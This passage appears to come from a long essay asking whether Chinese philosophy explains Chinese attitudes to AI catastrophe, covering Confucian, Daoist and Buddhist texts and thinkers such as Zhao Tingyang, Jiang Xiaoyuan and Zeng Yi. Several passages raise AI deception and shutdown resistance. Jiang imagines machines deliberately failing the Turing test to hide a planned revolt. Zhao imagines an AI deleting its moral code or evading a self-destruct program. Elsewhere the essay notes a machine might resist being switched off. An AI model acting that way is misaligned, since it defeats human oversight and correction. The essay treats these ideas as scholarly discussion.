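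Gai suggests that superintelligence would come from the human pursuit of transcendence and could help people achieve it sooner. Li similarly thinks that merging with AI might extend human existence "into new territories". Someone who saw AI as humanity's next stage might accept even the disappearance of biological humans. That would be real calm about AI catastrophe, and non-anthropocentrism would help to explain it. But this view is rare, and two philosophers raising it as a possibility does not show that many people in China share it.

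Song could reply that people may feel easier about AI because they grew up with stories of friendly immortals, whether or not the stories give them a logical reason to. If so, that would be a genuine cultural effect, but the evidence for it would have to come from studying people rather than texts. The book's contributors offer a small and unrepresentative test, since they know these traditions better than almost anyone, yet they disagree about AI. Gai is optimistic about superintelligence, and Li would give AI a place in the Confucian moral order as one of the "things" (*wu*, 物) that a good person values. Gan Chunsong, also a Confucian, is horrified by the thought of self-aware machines with goals of their own.

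The second premise is also doubtful, partly because its defenders concede evidence against it. Song admits that a human-centred outlook prevails in industrialising China, and describes the worries of her Confucian contributors as "still human-centric". The workshop report concedes that Chinese attitudes to AI "often seem to mirror" the Western picture of master and slave, which it attributes to 150 years of imported ideas. It adds that the older traditions have not disappeared. That is surely true, but their survival does not show that they shape how ordinary Chinese people feel about superintelligence. Zhang Baichun, a historian of technology, told the same workshop that ancient thinkers distrusted machines but invention continued anyway. Song summarised his case as showing that the philosophies of ancient China did not seem to inhibit its technologies. If the philosophers' disapproval did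 so little to stop people building machines, the tolerance in their thought may also have little effect on whether people fear AI today.

Respect for nature can also count *against* AI. Song says that people should sometimes suppress AI for this reason, and she adds in the introduction that several of her contributors want restraint on the same grounds. She then describes a "different perspective" from which the same outlook is soothing, but does not explain when a person would take one perspective or the other. Robin Wang, a Daoist philosopher who contributed to the book, would judge AI by whether it brings humans closer to the *dao* or estranges them from nature, or even annihilates them. Her position is sensible, but a Daoist who holds it needs to find out whether AI is dangerous before deciding how to feel about it.

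### Living with change

Song's second idea rests mainly on the *Book of Changes* (*Yijing* or *I Ching*), which began as a manual of divination. It consists of 64 hexagrams, which are figures of six lines, each solid or broken, with short verdicts on each figure and a group of later commentaries known as the Ten Wings. After it became a classic in 135 BCE, educated people often read it as philosophy. According to Song, it taught readers that the basic condition of the universe is constant change rather than fixed being. Zhuangzi praised those who adapt, and Buddhists regard the changing world we perceive as partly an illusion. On this view, people raised on such ideas should find uncertainty normal, including uncertainty about AI.

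If a philosophy of harmony were enough to calm people about AI, it should also calm them about pandemics, unemployment and lost privacy. The surveys give little sign of such general calm, since the Beijing students were about as worried about AI in daily life as American adults. Welcoming change doesn't prevent fear of AI either. California's software engineers adopted the motto "move fast and break things", and many of the most frightening predictions about AI have come from the same area.

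A catastrophe is also an unusual kind of change because it can be permanent. Song quotes Richard Wilhelm, the German missionary who translated the *Changes*, as writing that "there is no situation without a way out". But extinction has no way out, and neither, by definition, does a permanent loss of control. Someone who took Wilhelm literally might be calm because they believed nothing final could happen to humanity, but they would be denying the risk rather than accepting it. Someone who already believed in the risk would get no comfort from him.

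The Buddhist version comes closest to covering extinction, since humanity is presumably as impermanent as everything else. But Song's account of Mahayana Buddhism, the main branch in China, centres on the bodhisattva, who resolves to free every sentient being from suffering. A bodhisattva would be very unlikely to feel relaxed about a technology that might kill billions of those beings.

The *Changes* itself is a less soothing book than Song's summary suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Philosophy of Change (Yijing)*, "fear and anxiety" (*youhuan*, 憂患) is a main theme of one of the Ten Wings. That text links the popularity of hexagram divination to the fall of the Shang dynasty, whose last king lost his realm through recklessness, and was meant to shock readers out of arrogance and complacency. In the opening hexagram, a dragon rises line by line from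 hiding into flight, and at the top it becomes an "arrogant dragon" that will regret its confidence. The order of the hexagrams is also unsettling. The sixty-third, Ferrying Complete, has every line in its proper place and would have made a happy ending, but the book ends with the sixty-fourth, Ferrying Incomplete, in which every line is in the wrong place.

The encyclopedia entry also describes a consoling side of the *Changes*. Divination was supposed to quiet the mind, and even the badly arranged final hexagram is full of potential for recovery. A careful reader might well become calmer while still watching for trouble. Song calls the Confucian version "humanistic dynamism", meaning that people anticipate changes and manage them. If this outlook were applied to AI, we would expect steady preparation against loss of control, not indifference. Chinese officials who promote AI while drafting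 measures against losing control of it fit that description quite well, but so do many officials elsewhere who have never read the *Changes*.

### Looking for the fault in ourselves

The last of Song's ideas is self-cultivation. Confucians, Daoists and Buddhists all teach that a good society begins with individuals who examine and restrain themselves. Song writes in *Context and Inquiry* that AI, as a human product, can exhibit "nothing but our values and levels of consciousness". On this view, rules will not make AI kind if greedy and competitive people build it, but people who become more compassionate will be better role models for AI and will provide healthier data for its training. Liu Fenghe, who writes from a Buddhist standpoint, compares every other remedy to drawing water with a bamboo basket, which cannot hold it. In a University of Tokyo lecture in *Ideas for a Changing World*,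 Song (2025) still gave "collective human self-introspection" as the "first order priority".

This is a puzzling explanation of calm, because someone who believes that AI will inherit its makers' character, and then looks at the makers, has a fairly good reason to be alarmed. Song complains of zero-sum competition, the urge to maximise wealth and "unbridled individualism". Liu calls for self-awakening because he thinks humans face existential risks. Their view shifts the fear from the machine to the engineer, the investor and the rival government, and leaves open how large the fear should be. It could still reduce panic, because people who have something to do tend to panic less, but a person can calmly work on their character while believing that catastrophe is likely.

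The people whom Song contrasts with Chinese philosophers also commonly locate the problem in human beings. Jan Krikke, in his Asia Times essay, interprets the Western scientists who signed open letters against superintelligence as doubting the intentions behind AI more than they fear intelligence itself. If he is right, they share this view, and they responded by calling for a halt.

Self-cultivation would also do little about one of the main routes to loss of control. Kind and honest engineers can give a machine a goal that differs slightly from what they wanted, and a sufficiently capable machine may pursue that goal in ways they cannot stop. The engineers' virtue would help mainly if it made them cautious enough to slow down or refuse to build the machine. Timing is also a problem, because Confucians regard self-cultivation as the work of a lifetime and AI is developing quickly. Participants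 at an earlier workshop that fed into the book agreed that this speed is what makes AI frightening, according to the Berggruen Institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers*.

### Doubting that machines will surpass people

Song briefly mentions that many Chinese philosophers doubt machines will surpass people, and this doubt may explain more about Chinese attitudes to AI catastrophe than her three main ideas do. The report on the earlier workshop similarly states as a "matter of fact" that AI cannot *for now* threaten humanity's existence. These are beliefs about what machines can do, so their truth does not depend on who holds them, and an engineer with no interest in Daoism could hold them for the same reasons.

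Song nevertheless presents this doubt as part of her case for non-anthropocentrism. Some of her contributors do derive it from Chinese traditions. Liu argues that only Being, his term for the fundamental nature of the universe, can produce consciousness. He concludes that a human mind, as a manifestation of Being, cannot create another mind in a machine. Di Toro reports Robin Wang's view that AI cannot grasp *ziran* (自然), the spontaneity with which the *dao* moves. Chinese philosophy can therefore reduce fear of AI by persuading people that machines will always lack something.

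Liu's comfort, however, comes from the belief that humans have something special, which is close to the opposite of non-anthropocentrism. Gai is at ease because AI might become a higher being, and Liu because it never could. Both may be sincere, and people in one country can be calm for incompatible reasons, but that makes it misleading to name "Chinese philosophy" as a single cause. Even if Liu's argument were sound, it would not rule out catastrophe, because a system could resist correction without being conscious.

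People who are calm because they think superhuman AI is impossible or very distant should become less calm as machines improve, but better machines should make little difference to people who are calm because they see themselves as one part of a larger order. A pollster could distinguish the two groups by asking the same Chinese respondents every year about their fears and about what they expect machines to achieve. Those expectations are not fixed. Song's 2025 lecture slides still described machine intelligence as confined to particular domains, a doubtful description of that year's general-purpose models. By June 2026 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai was discussing artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an age with ethical problems of its own, to judge by the title of Yang (2026), *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*.

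### Three meanings of harmony

Writers often summarise all this by saying that Chinese culture values harmony. In Song's own work, harmony is mostly a recommendation for how people should think, in China and elsewhere, rather than a description of how they already do. *Context and Inquiry* ends by proposing that the whole world adopt harmony and compassion as "foundational values" for the age of AI, because the alternative is rivalry and zero-sum thinking. The word "harmony" also has at least three meanings in discussions of China and AI, and an argument that shifts between them can seem stronger than it is.

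Harmony in the classical sense (*he*, 和) depends on difference. Confucius says in the *Analects*, the collection of his sayings, that the noble person harmonises without conforming, while the petty person conforms without harmonising. The philosopher Li Chenyang describes harmony as an unending process that requires different parties, tension between them, coordination, mutual transformation and renewal. He distinguishes it from the fixed, mathematical harmony of the Greek philosopher Pythagoras, in which the parts only have to fit a pattern that already exists.

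On Li's account, harmony requires each side to adjust to the other, so an AI system that nobody can correct is not in harmony with people, even if there is no visible conflict. Loss of control would therefore be a failure of harmony in the classical sense. The ideal gives people a reason to want to avoid that outcome, but it doesn't give them grounds to expect that they will. Di Toro argues that harmony between humans and machines would require both to take the morally noble person as a model, which involves self-discipline. She leaves open whether a machine without a body or feelings could develop in this way.

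The second meaning is political and mainly concerns social order. In 2004 Hu Jintao, then China's president, began promoting a "harmonious society", and although Xi Jinping uses the word less, it remains part of official language. This meaning is somewhat at odds with the *Analects*, since a government that wants less open disagreement is asking for something close to the conformity that Confucius looked down on. An official who values this kind of harmony will worry about AI when it threatens order, but may have no view on extinction. The minister of state security's concern with deepfakes and influence operations is consistent with this.

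Harmony is also a principle in Chinese documents on AI ethics. In 2021 a national expert committee issued the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which tells developers to "promote human–computer harmony and friendliness". The Chinese word is *hexie* (和谐), the modern compound, rather than the single character used in the *Analects*. The phrase appears under the heading of human welfare. The committee also required AI to be controllable and named humans as "the ultimately responsible entities". Other official texts of the period also emphasize control. A 2019 report on AI's ethical risks called for systems to be explainable so that people could keep control of them, and in 2022 the foreign ministry urged governments to pay attention to "worst-case scenarios". Harmony in these documents is an aim, and the officials who set it apparently did not expect it to come about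 on its own.

Di Toro's survey is useful, but it blurs different meanings of harmony. She quotes Confucius on harmony without conformity and concludes that human–computer harmony is consistent with his teaching. It may be, but Confucius was talking about how a good person gets along with other people, and many policies are consistent with the *Analects* without having come from it. She also finds an echo of Chinese non-anthropocentrism in the Norms. Yet the committee asked for AI to be "people-centered" (*yi ren wei ben*, 以人为本) and placed final responsibility on humans, which suggests that it did not want to treat people and machines as equals. Di Toro contrasts the Norms with European guidelines that openly assert human primacy. The tone does differ, but in practice both documents call for a human to be in charge.

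Zeng Yi is an awkward case for the claim that valuing harmony makes people calm about AI. The Berggruen Institute lists him as a contributor to the Chinese edition of Song's book, with an essay on building a harmonious society of humans and AI. Three years after that edition appeared, he warned the Security Council about extinction. These positions need not conflict, since a person may work for harmony between humans and AI because he fears what will happen without it. An article on the *Nishan Forum*, held at the birthplace of Confucius, also combines harmony with concern about AI. It describes harmony as a core Chinese value and calls for rules to be in place before AI's abilities outpace people's capacity to manage them.

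### The civilisational version

Krikke's Asia Times essay is a stronger and simpler version of the argument. He wrote it in response to an open letter, signed mostly by Western public figures, that called for a ban or moratorium on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be developed safely. Krikke traces the letter to "Promethean guilt", the Western suspicion that unrestrained invention ends in disaster, which he follows from *Frankenstein* to the Manhattan Project. He writes that China's approach is "less ideological than civilizational". He takes up the idea that intelligence is part of nature and adds that technology extends human order and does not threaten it.

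Krikke goes well beyond Song, who writes mainly about philosophers, by making claims about policymakers, planners and a civilisation. He also drops her "probably" and "perhaps", along with her concession that AI is not natural and that respect for nature may require people to suppress it. Krikke supports his case with a line from the Confucian philosopher Tu Weiming, who calls humanity the "self-conscious agent" of the transformation of heaven and earth. That gives humans a higher role than Song's account does, and it fits poorly with the idea that intelligence is spread evenly through nature.

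Krikke's essay invokes ancient traditions, but when he says directly what the "Chinese calm" consists of, he describes trust in the social system's ability to coordinate and confidence that the institutions that steered industrialisation can manage AI as well. That may be a good explanation, but it rests mostly on recent experience of government. People can acquire such trust by watching their city get a metro, without having read Zhuangzi, and they can lose it after a few bad years. The letter calling for a temporary prohibition on superintelligence also drew interest in China. In February 2026 China Daily carried an interview headlined "Better slow than sorry", in which a commentator from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked Zeng about the letter.

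Krikke thinks both sides have something to learn, and he concedes that Chinese confidence can look "dangerously complacent". The other Asia Times essay makes a much bolder claim about who is best prepared to steer superintelligence. It relies on Lawrence Taub, an American futurist who divided history into ages led in turn by spiritual leaders, warriors, merchants, workers and then spiritual leaders again. Taub expected Confucian East Asia to dominate the end of the workers' age and to perfect the machines that make work unnecessary. The essay argues that Confucians will cope better when nobody needs a job because they have spent two millennia asking what a human being is for. It includes a dissent from William Kelly, a scholar of Taub's work, who thinks East Asia will face the same spiritual void as the West.

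A loss of purpose is not an AI catastrophe, and the essay reaches that subject only when it turns to the "control problem". It predicts that East Asians will put the problem in Confucian terms, asking how to make the machine serve the long-term flourishing of the whole rather than how to protect individual freedom from it. Both questions assume that people can still decide what the machine serves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the essay quotes, was warning that they might not be able to. The essay does not answer him, and near the end simply asserts that machines are "not coming to destroy us".

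Krikke proposes to answer the control problem by reconciling East and West through cybernetics, the science of feedback and control that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener developed in the 1940s. People would begin with an ethical intention, turn it into measurable targets, and correct the system as it runs. Wiener himself was less hopeful about intentions. *Cultivating Intelligence*, Urbanomic's excerpt from a book on AI and China, recounts how he illustrated the danger with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a poor family wishes for money and receives the insurance payment for their dead son. The family meant no harm. Wiener feared that a machine would grant a wish in the same way, doing what people had told it to do regardless of what they wanted.

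## Chinese thinkers who do fear AI, and older Chinese distrust of machines

Chinese writers had misgivings about machines about two thousand years before Wiener, and several living Chinese thinkers believe AI could end humanity. Both facts count against the claim that Chinese tradition leaves little room for fear of machines. But the old texts are limited evidence, because their writers feared something other than AI catastrophe.

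### The gardener and the well-sweep

The best-known passage comes from the twelfth chapter of the *Zhuangzi*, which most scholars think later followers wrote. Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, is travelling home from the south when he sees an old man watering a vegetable garden. The man climbs down into a well through a passage he has dug, fills a jar, carries it up and pours it out. Zigong tells him that a well-sweep, a wooden beam weighted at the back to help lift the bucket, can water a hundred plots in a day with hardly any effort.

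The gardener flushes with anger and then laughs. He says he learned from his teacher that people who have machines will have machine affairs, and that these lead to a "machine heart" (*jixin*, 機心). Such a heart spoils a person's simplicity and unsettles the spirit, and the *dao* no longer supports someone whose spirit is unsettled. He adds that he knows about well-sweeps but would be ashamed to use one.

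In modern Chinese *jixin* means a scheming mind, which is close to what worries the gardener in the *Zhuangzi*. He thinks a man who keeps looking for the easiest way to get water will end up looking for the easiest way to do everything, including dealing with other people, but he isn't afraid of losing control of the well-sweep.

The rest of the story makes his refusal look less admirable. Zigong is so shaken that he walks thirty *li* (roughly twelve kilometres) before he recovers, and he decides the gardener is a better man than he is. But when he tells Confucius about the meeting, Confucius says the gardener looks after what is inside him and neglects what is outside, and calls him a practitioner of the arts of Hundun, the mythical figure of primal chaos. This description includes the character *jia* (假), which may mean that the gardener is a bogus practitioner. Confucius suggests that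 a truly simple person could live in the ordinary world without astonishing anybody. Since Confucius is sometimes a sage in the *Zhuangzi* and sometimes a figure of fun, it is hard to be sure the author agreed with him.

Two chapters later a music master mentions the same device with approval, and his account is a fairly good description of a machine under human control. He says a well-sweep goes down when someone pulls it and up when they let go, and that it gives no offence because it is pulled by people rather than pulling them.

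Other thinkers from before the Qin state unified China in 221 BCE had different complaints. The *Laozi* links sharp tools with disorder in the state, and describes an ideal small country where people have boats and carriages but never ride in them. Mozi, the founder of the Mohists, heard that the craftsman Gongshu Ban had made a wooden bird that stayed in the air for three days. He told Gongshu that the bird was worth less than a linchpin, which a carpenter can cut in a moment and which lets a cart carry a heavy load. The *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic that Han scholars compiled partly from older material, prescribes death for people who confuse the masses with strange devices.

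Zhang Baichun and Tian Miao devote a chapter of *Imagining AI* to these pre-Qin attitudes and their influence on Chinese technology. Zhang had earlier told the Berggruen workshop that invention continued despite the disapproval. Later thinkers also found ways around it. Big Think cites Shen Kuo, an eleventh-century Confucian who recorded the scientific discoveries of his time and saw no contradiction between technology and Confucius's teachings. Buddhists were among the first to adopt printing.

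These passages refute the idea that Chinese thinkers were always at ease with machines. But the gardener feared for his character, the *Laozi* warns of a threat to social peace, and Mozi objected to wasting skilled labour. A critic who cites the gardener as proof that Chinese people are likely to fear superintelligence infers modern opinion from an ancient text, just as the people they are criticising do.

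### Early Confucians on human superiority

A more direct challenge to Song's account comes from Hans-Georg Moeller, a philosopher at the University of Macau. In *Early Confucian "Human Supremacy" and Its Daoist Critique* (2023), he argues that two founding Confucian texts place humans above nature, which Song says Chinese thinkers do not do. His article is about the dispute between early Confucians and Daoists, not about AI.

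One of the texts is the *Xunzi*, named after a Confucian of the third century BCE. It ranks everything in the world by the qualities it has. Fire and water have energy but no life, plants have life but no knowledge, and animals have knowledge but no righteousness. Humans have all four and are therefore "the most valuable under Heaven". They are weaker than bulls and slower than horses, yet they put both to work, because only humans can form a society with proper ranks. Moeller takes this to mean that morality both enables and entitles people to rule other creatures.

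The other text, the *Mengzi*, tells a story with the same point. At first water covers the land, plants grow everywhere and wild animals press in on people. Sage rulers channel the floods, and one of them sets fire to the mountains and valleys to drive the animals away. Even then, people who are well fed and idle sink back towards the level of beasts, so the sages teach them the proper relations between father and son, ruler and subject, husband and wife. Mengzi then accuses rival philosophers of reducing people to animals. In Moeller's reading, Mengzi saw human supremacy as a precarious achievement that good rulers worried about constantly.

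Moeller thinks that some Daoist stories in the *Zhuangzi* satirize Confucian humanism and were meant to help people live with more ease. In one, two well-meaning emperors notice that their host Hundun has no face, and they kill him by drilling seven holes in his head to make him look human. In another, a ruler finds a rare seabird and entertains it with court music and fine meat until it dies.

If Moeller is right, the claim that Chinese tradition is non-anthropocentric fits the Daoists much better than it fits two of the most important early Confucians. Gloria Luque-Moya, however, writing in the same journal issue, finds a harmonious relationship between humans and nature in early Confucianism. An anonymous reviewer of Moeller's article objected that he had ignored passages on conservation, and he replied that early Confucians saw no conflict between looking after the land and dominating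 the animals on it. Zhang Zai, whom Song quotes, lived more than a thousand years after Xunzi, and Moeller himself says that modern Confucians care less about separating humans from animals. The non-anthropocentric reading may therefore fairly describe one strand of Confucianism, but Song's argument depends on it holding for the tradition in general.

It isn't clear what Xunzi would have thought of AI. His ranking could be reassuring, since a machine might be far stronger or quicker than people and still, like an ox, lack the moral sense that would entitle it to rule. But it could also be alarming, because someone who believes that civilisation depends on humans staying in charge has good reason to fear a machine that nobody can correct.

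### Zhao Tingyang and the gamble on technology

Of living philosophers, Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences draws the most alarming conclusion from the Chinese classics. He is best known for reviving *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"), the ancient ideal of a single political order for the whole world. In 2018 he published an essay in Chinese on AI's "near worries" and "distant concerns", an allusion to Confucius's warning in the *Analects* that people who give no thought to what is distant will soon have troubles close at hand. His essay in the volume Song edited also covers both kinds of worry.

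He is not very worried about mass unemployment, because earlier technological revolutions created new jobs. He worries more that people who no longer work, and who get everything from machines, will stop needing one another. He also expects a small class to keep longer lives and higher intelligence for itself. The excluded majority might prefer mutual destruction to permanent inferiority, so a war over these advantages could destroy humanity before any machine was able to threaten it.

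Zhao's long-term concern is a machine with self-awareness and free will. He thinks teaching it to be good would fail, because people disagree about values and a machine that adopted one group's values would oppose everyone else. A self-aware machine would also have its own interests, and would probably delete a moral code that served only humans, as if it were a virus. Zhao considers giving AI human emotions and desires the most dubious research in the field, because they are the source of cruelty. If a superintelligence must exist, he hopes it will want nothing at all. He compares its ideal state of mind to Zhuangzi's description of having "lost himself".

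Zhao argues that nobody should develop a technology capable of destroying the human species. He bases this rule on *shengsheng* (生生), the continual production of life, a principle he finds in the *Book of Changes*. The ancient Chinese used the word *zuo* (作), "making", for great inventions such as ploughs, fishing nets, boats and writing. In his view, all of these were meant to secure a future for people, so an invention that might end human life contradicts the purpose of inventing.

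Zhao discusses several safeguards. Humans and AI would need almost unlimited energy so that they did not compete for it. Engineers might also build in a program that destroys the machine if it tries to rewrite itself, though he admits that this is a philosopher's fancy. A clever enough machine might get round the program, and if people had come to depend on the machine, its destruction would also cause a disaster. He concludes that the only sure method is to forbid the development of all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself. Such a ban would require a world political system, which does not exist.

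Zhao agrees with much of what Song says. Both blame much of the trouble on a European idea of the human being as self-made master, and both rely on the *Book of Changes*. But Song finds in the book a reason to be at ease with uncertainty, while Zhao finds a reason to ban a whole class of machines. Drawing on this tradition does not calm Zhao, which counts against the claim that such ideas lower worry by themselves.

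Zhao is less convincing about machines when he argues that one without self-awareness can never be truly dangerous, however powerful, because people can always control it. A machine could resist correction without being aware of itself, because being switched off would prevent it from reaching its goal. He also argues that a computer asked for the last digit of pi would go on calculating for ever, but a present-day chatbot replies that there isn't one. If he is wrong about self-awareness, anyone who accepts his rule against life-threatening inventions should fear AI more than he does.

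### Jiang Xiaoyuan and the tiger

Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, came to a similar fear for different reasons. Liu Liyuan (2015), in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, quotes him as saying that AI and biological engineering are the two most dangerous things people are doing. Jiang rejected the common argument that a creation cannot surpass its creator. He pointed out that no theorem proves this and that children are often cleverer than their parents.

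Jiang illustrated his worry with a board-game program that kept improving by studying expert games on the internet, until he won less than 20 percent of the time. He then tried a Ming dynasty opening that was missing from its database, and his winning rate rose to 70 percent. A programmer could have fixed this by adding a rule to learn from any opponent who kept beating it, but Jiang wondered whether the program could ever come up with such a rule by itself. He had no evidence that any program had done this, but he feared that people would notice only when it was too late. To avoid suspicion, he suggested, machines planning a revolt would agree to fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation.

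In July 2017 Jiang debated these fears in public with the computer scientist Wei Hui of Fudan University, the brain scientist Lin Longnian and the sociologist Yu Hai, on a panel that Wenhui Bao held after a lecture by Wei Hui. According to Wenhui Bao's record of the debate (2017), Jiang said that AI would cause mass unemployment and irreversible instability, and might eventually destroy humanity. He compared its developers to people who raise a tiger cub and tell themselves that it is still too small to eat anyone. He thought they should decide whether to keep a tiger before they start feeding it.

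Yu supported him with a line from the *Book of Changes*, that the great virtue of heaven and earth is to give life. If AI led to human extinction, Yu argued, it would violate the highest principle. Lin answered that extinction wasn't certain, and that there was a fifty-fifty chance of humans wiping out the machines or the machines wiping out humans. Jiang asked why, in that case, anyone would build them.

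Lin replied that American and British scientists would carry on even if China stopped, and that China knew from its own history what happened to countries that fell behind. Jiang more or less gave in. He had divided controversial technologies into those that nobody needs to pursue and those that a country now has no choice but to pursue, and he put AI in the second group. Although he believed AI might destroy humanity, he said China should develop military AI in the spirit in which it had built its nuclear bombs.

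Wei was more relaxed, but he also thought researchers might have to slow down if they came close to simulating human consciousness, citing two Hollywood films. Lin disagreed and expected every major country to spend heavily on conscious robots. An audience member suggested that humans and machines might evolve together, but this did not reassure Jiang. In the exchange, printed in Wenhui Bao, he said that once engineers could implant memories, people might no longer know who they were, and that merging with machines could turn out to be a gentle way of being eliminated. Li Chenyang, by contrast, hopes that merging will extend human existence.

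He Huaihong, an ethicist who taught for many years at Peking University, is more interested in power than in consciousness. In a Chinese article from 2018, he compares people's relation to machines with their relation to other things. Humans control stronger animals because humans are more intelligent. A machine that surpassed human intelligence could reverse that relation, with no guarantee that it would treat people better than they have treated animals. He argues for a preventive ethics in which designers worry less about giving machines friendly values and more about limiting what machines can do, above all by keeping them away from violence and confining them to specialised tasks. His proposal has a practical advantage over Zhao's because nobody has to establish whether a machine is self-aware before restricting it.

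### Zeng Yi

Zeng Yi is the hardest of these thinkers to classify because he has written about a harmonious society of humans and AI but has also warned the Security Council about human extinction. He told the Council that the risk exists because people have found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses and have given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect humanity.

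He tries to supply that reason in his work on harmony. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed combining outside supervision, in which humans keep the final decision, with an AI that cares about people of its own accord. They think such an AI would need a sense of self, to tell itself apart from others, and then empathy, to understand what others feel. In talks Zeng has borrowed the language of Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty Confucian who taught that people have an innate knowledge of good and evil. Zeng thinks today's AI systems lack this knowledge and that their makers have not yet found a way to provide it.

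Zeng's vision of harmony is therefore consistent with his warning, because it is his plan for avoiding the danger he warns about. But it conflicts with Zhao's advice. Zeng's long-term remedy is a machine with a self and feelings, which is what Zhao fears most and wants to forbid. Both men draw on Chinese philosophy and fear extinction, but they disagree about whether to build such a machine. A researcher who knows only that a Chinese philosopher values harmony and fears AI therefore cannot infer which machines he would allow.

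### Whether the dissenters are exceptions

Defenders of the philosophical explanation can reply that it describes a tendency. Many Chinese philosophers may be calmer than their Western colleagues even if Zhao, Jiang, He and Zeng are not, just as some Dutch people are short although the Dutch are tall on average. This is a sound reply, and no list of frightened individuals could refute a claim about a tendency. But people know that the Dutch are tall because researchers have measured many of them. Song's evidence for a tendency among philosophers is also a small selection of them, so it proves as little about Chinese philosophers in general as the four worried thinkers do.

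A defender of the cultural explanation can certainly find more thinkers who are calm about AI. Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, accept that AI might become conscious, but use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and AI could still live in harmony. Yuan argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings* that the risks come from how people use AI, which depends in turn on how a society organises production. This argument is Marxist and does not draw on Daoism. Bell worries that old people will grow too fond of robot carers, and suggests making the robots ugly. Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan, complains that science-fiction films give the public unnecessary hopes of AI and unnecessary panic about it. His complaint is also some evidence against the defender, because he would have had less reason to write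 it if he thought the people around him were already calm.

By contrast, Yang Qingfeng (2025), also at Fudan, argues that superintelligence would break with earlier AI, not just be a better tool, and that it raises a question about human existence. He published the argument in *Social Sciences in China*, a leading state-run journal, which suggests that a Chinese academic can raise the subject without losing respectability.

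Another possible defence is that the worried thinkers have absorbed Western fears. This fits Jiang fairly well. Shortly before his 2015 interview, he helped translate a collection of science fiction from the British journal *Nature*, including about ten stories on AI that mostly end badly. It fits Zhao much less well, because his rule against dangerous inventions comes from the *Book of Changes*. The defence would also be circular if defenders counted every calm philosopher as Chinese and every frightened one as Westernised, because no philosopher could then be evidence against the theory.

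No survey of Chinese philosophers on AI catastrophe seems to be public, but one would be fairly easy to run. David Bourget and David Chalmers have twice polled professional philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, on the main questions of their field. Researchers could draw a random sample from Chinese philosophy departments and a matching one from American or European departments. They could then ask both groups how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control. If 20 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other thought it at least moderately likely, about 140 answers from each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

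The survey should also ask which tradition each philosopher works in and when, if ever, they expect machines to surpass people. If specialists in Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism were calmer than Chinese colleagues who study logic or Kant, even among those who expected superhuman AI equally soon, that would be real support for the philosophical explanation. Calm people might simply be more likely to take up Daoism, though. If the specialists were no calmer, it would be hard to argue that the same ideas, in a much weaker form, keep the general public calm.

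## Robots and machine revolt in Chinese science fiction

Far more people in China have seen a film with a robot in it than have read Xunzi or Zhao Tingyang, so fiction seems more likely than philosophy to influence public attitudes to AI. One explanation based on fiction is that people in the West learned to fear machines from *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, while people in China grew up without such stories. This assumes that stories change what people fear, which needs separate evidence. But if Chinese writers and film-makers have been telling stories of machine revolt all along, the explanation fails whether or not stories have that effect.

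### None, fewer or less influential

Some people who make this argument imply that Chinese science fiction contains no robot uprisings, which a single example would disprove. Others say that uprisings are rarer in Chinese fiction than in American fiction, which only a count could establish. Chinese authors may also write plenty of uprisings that hardly anyone reads, so that no Chinese machine is as familiar as the Terminator. Checking that would require data on sales and audiences, including audiences in China for foreign films.

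In *Uncanny Valets*, an essay for Noema, Amanda Rees, a historian of science at the University of York, contrasts Anglo-American mistrust of intelligent machines with their warmer reception in China, Japan and South Korea. She explains the difference much as Song does, but traces the Western fear of losing humanity's unique position to monotheism. She adds that people who believe an animal or a place can have a spirit, as followers of Shinto do, can easily believe the same of a machine.

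However, Rees names no Chinese stories. Her evidence about China is a 2018 survey in which 65 percent of Chinese respondents expected robots and AI to improve job opportunities, and her fictional examples are mostly American or Japanese. She also qualifies the contrast, saying of several differences only that Westerners, at least, believe in them, and she concludes that attitudes are "much more nuanced and ambivalent" than an East-West division suggests. Her essay is a reasonable account of why people might welcome robots, but it does not support any of the three claims about Chinese fiction.

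In a Domino Theory article, Virginia Conn, who studies Chinese science fiction at Stevens Institute of Technology, says that robot uprisings appear far less often in Chinese stories than in American ones. She explains the difference mainly by American history. She and Nathaniel Isaacson, of North Carolina State University, think slavery has left Americans nervous about handing household labour to anyone, even a robot. If they are right, the American stories are the unusual ones, and Chinese tradition has little to do with the difference. However, Conn is relying on her impression as an expert and gives no count of stories.

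### The automaton in the *Liezi* and the robots of the late Qing

The best-known ancient Chinese robot story is in the *Liezi*, a Daoist book that most scholars think took its present form around 300 CE. A craftsman called Yan Shi presents King Mu of Zhou with an artificial man that walks, sings and dances. At the end of its performance it winks at the king's concubines. The king is furious and wants to execute Yan Shi, who hurriedly takes the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. The king experiments and finds that it cannot speak without its heart, see without its liver or walk without its kidneys. He is delighted and takes it home.

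The wink is an early case of a machine misbehaving, and the king nearly has the maker killed for it. But the king is angry because he thinks the figure is a man, and he calms down when he learns that it is a machine. The story also may not be purely Chinese, since a very similar one appears in a Buddhist text that the monk Dharmarakṣa translated in 285. Wu Yan, a leading historian of Chinese science fiction, starts his chapter of *Imagining AI* in the centuries before the Qin unification, but this long history includes very few robots before about 1900.

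Modern science fiction reached China in the last years of the Qing dynasty, partly through Japanese translations. China had recently lost a war to Japan, and many writers hoped that technology would save the country. In Wu Jianren's novel *The New Story of the Stone*, serialised in 1905 and 1906, the hero of the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* enters a technological Confucian empire, where a talking mechanical boy serves him tea. Smith's *Techno-Utopias and Robots in China's Past Futures* discusses this scene alongside the *Book of Great Unity* by the reformer Kang Youwei, who probably finished it in 1902. Kang expected machines shaped like birds and beasts to replace servants, and he chose machines because they have no *ren* (仁), or humaneness, and so cannot suffer.

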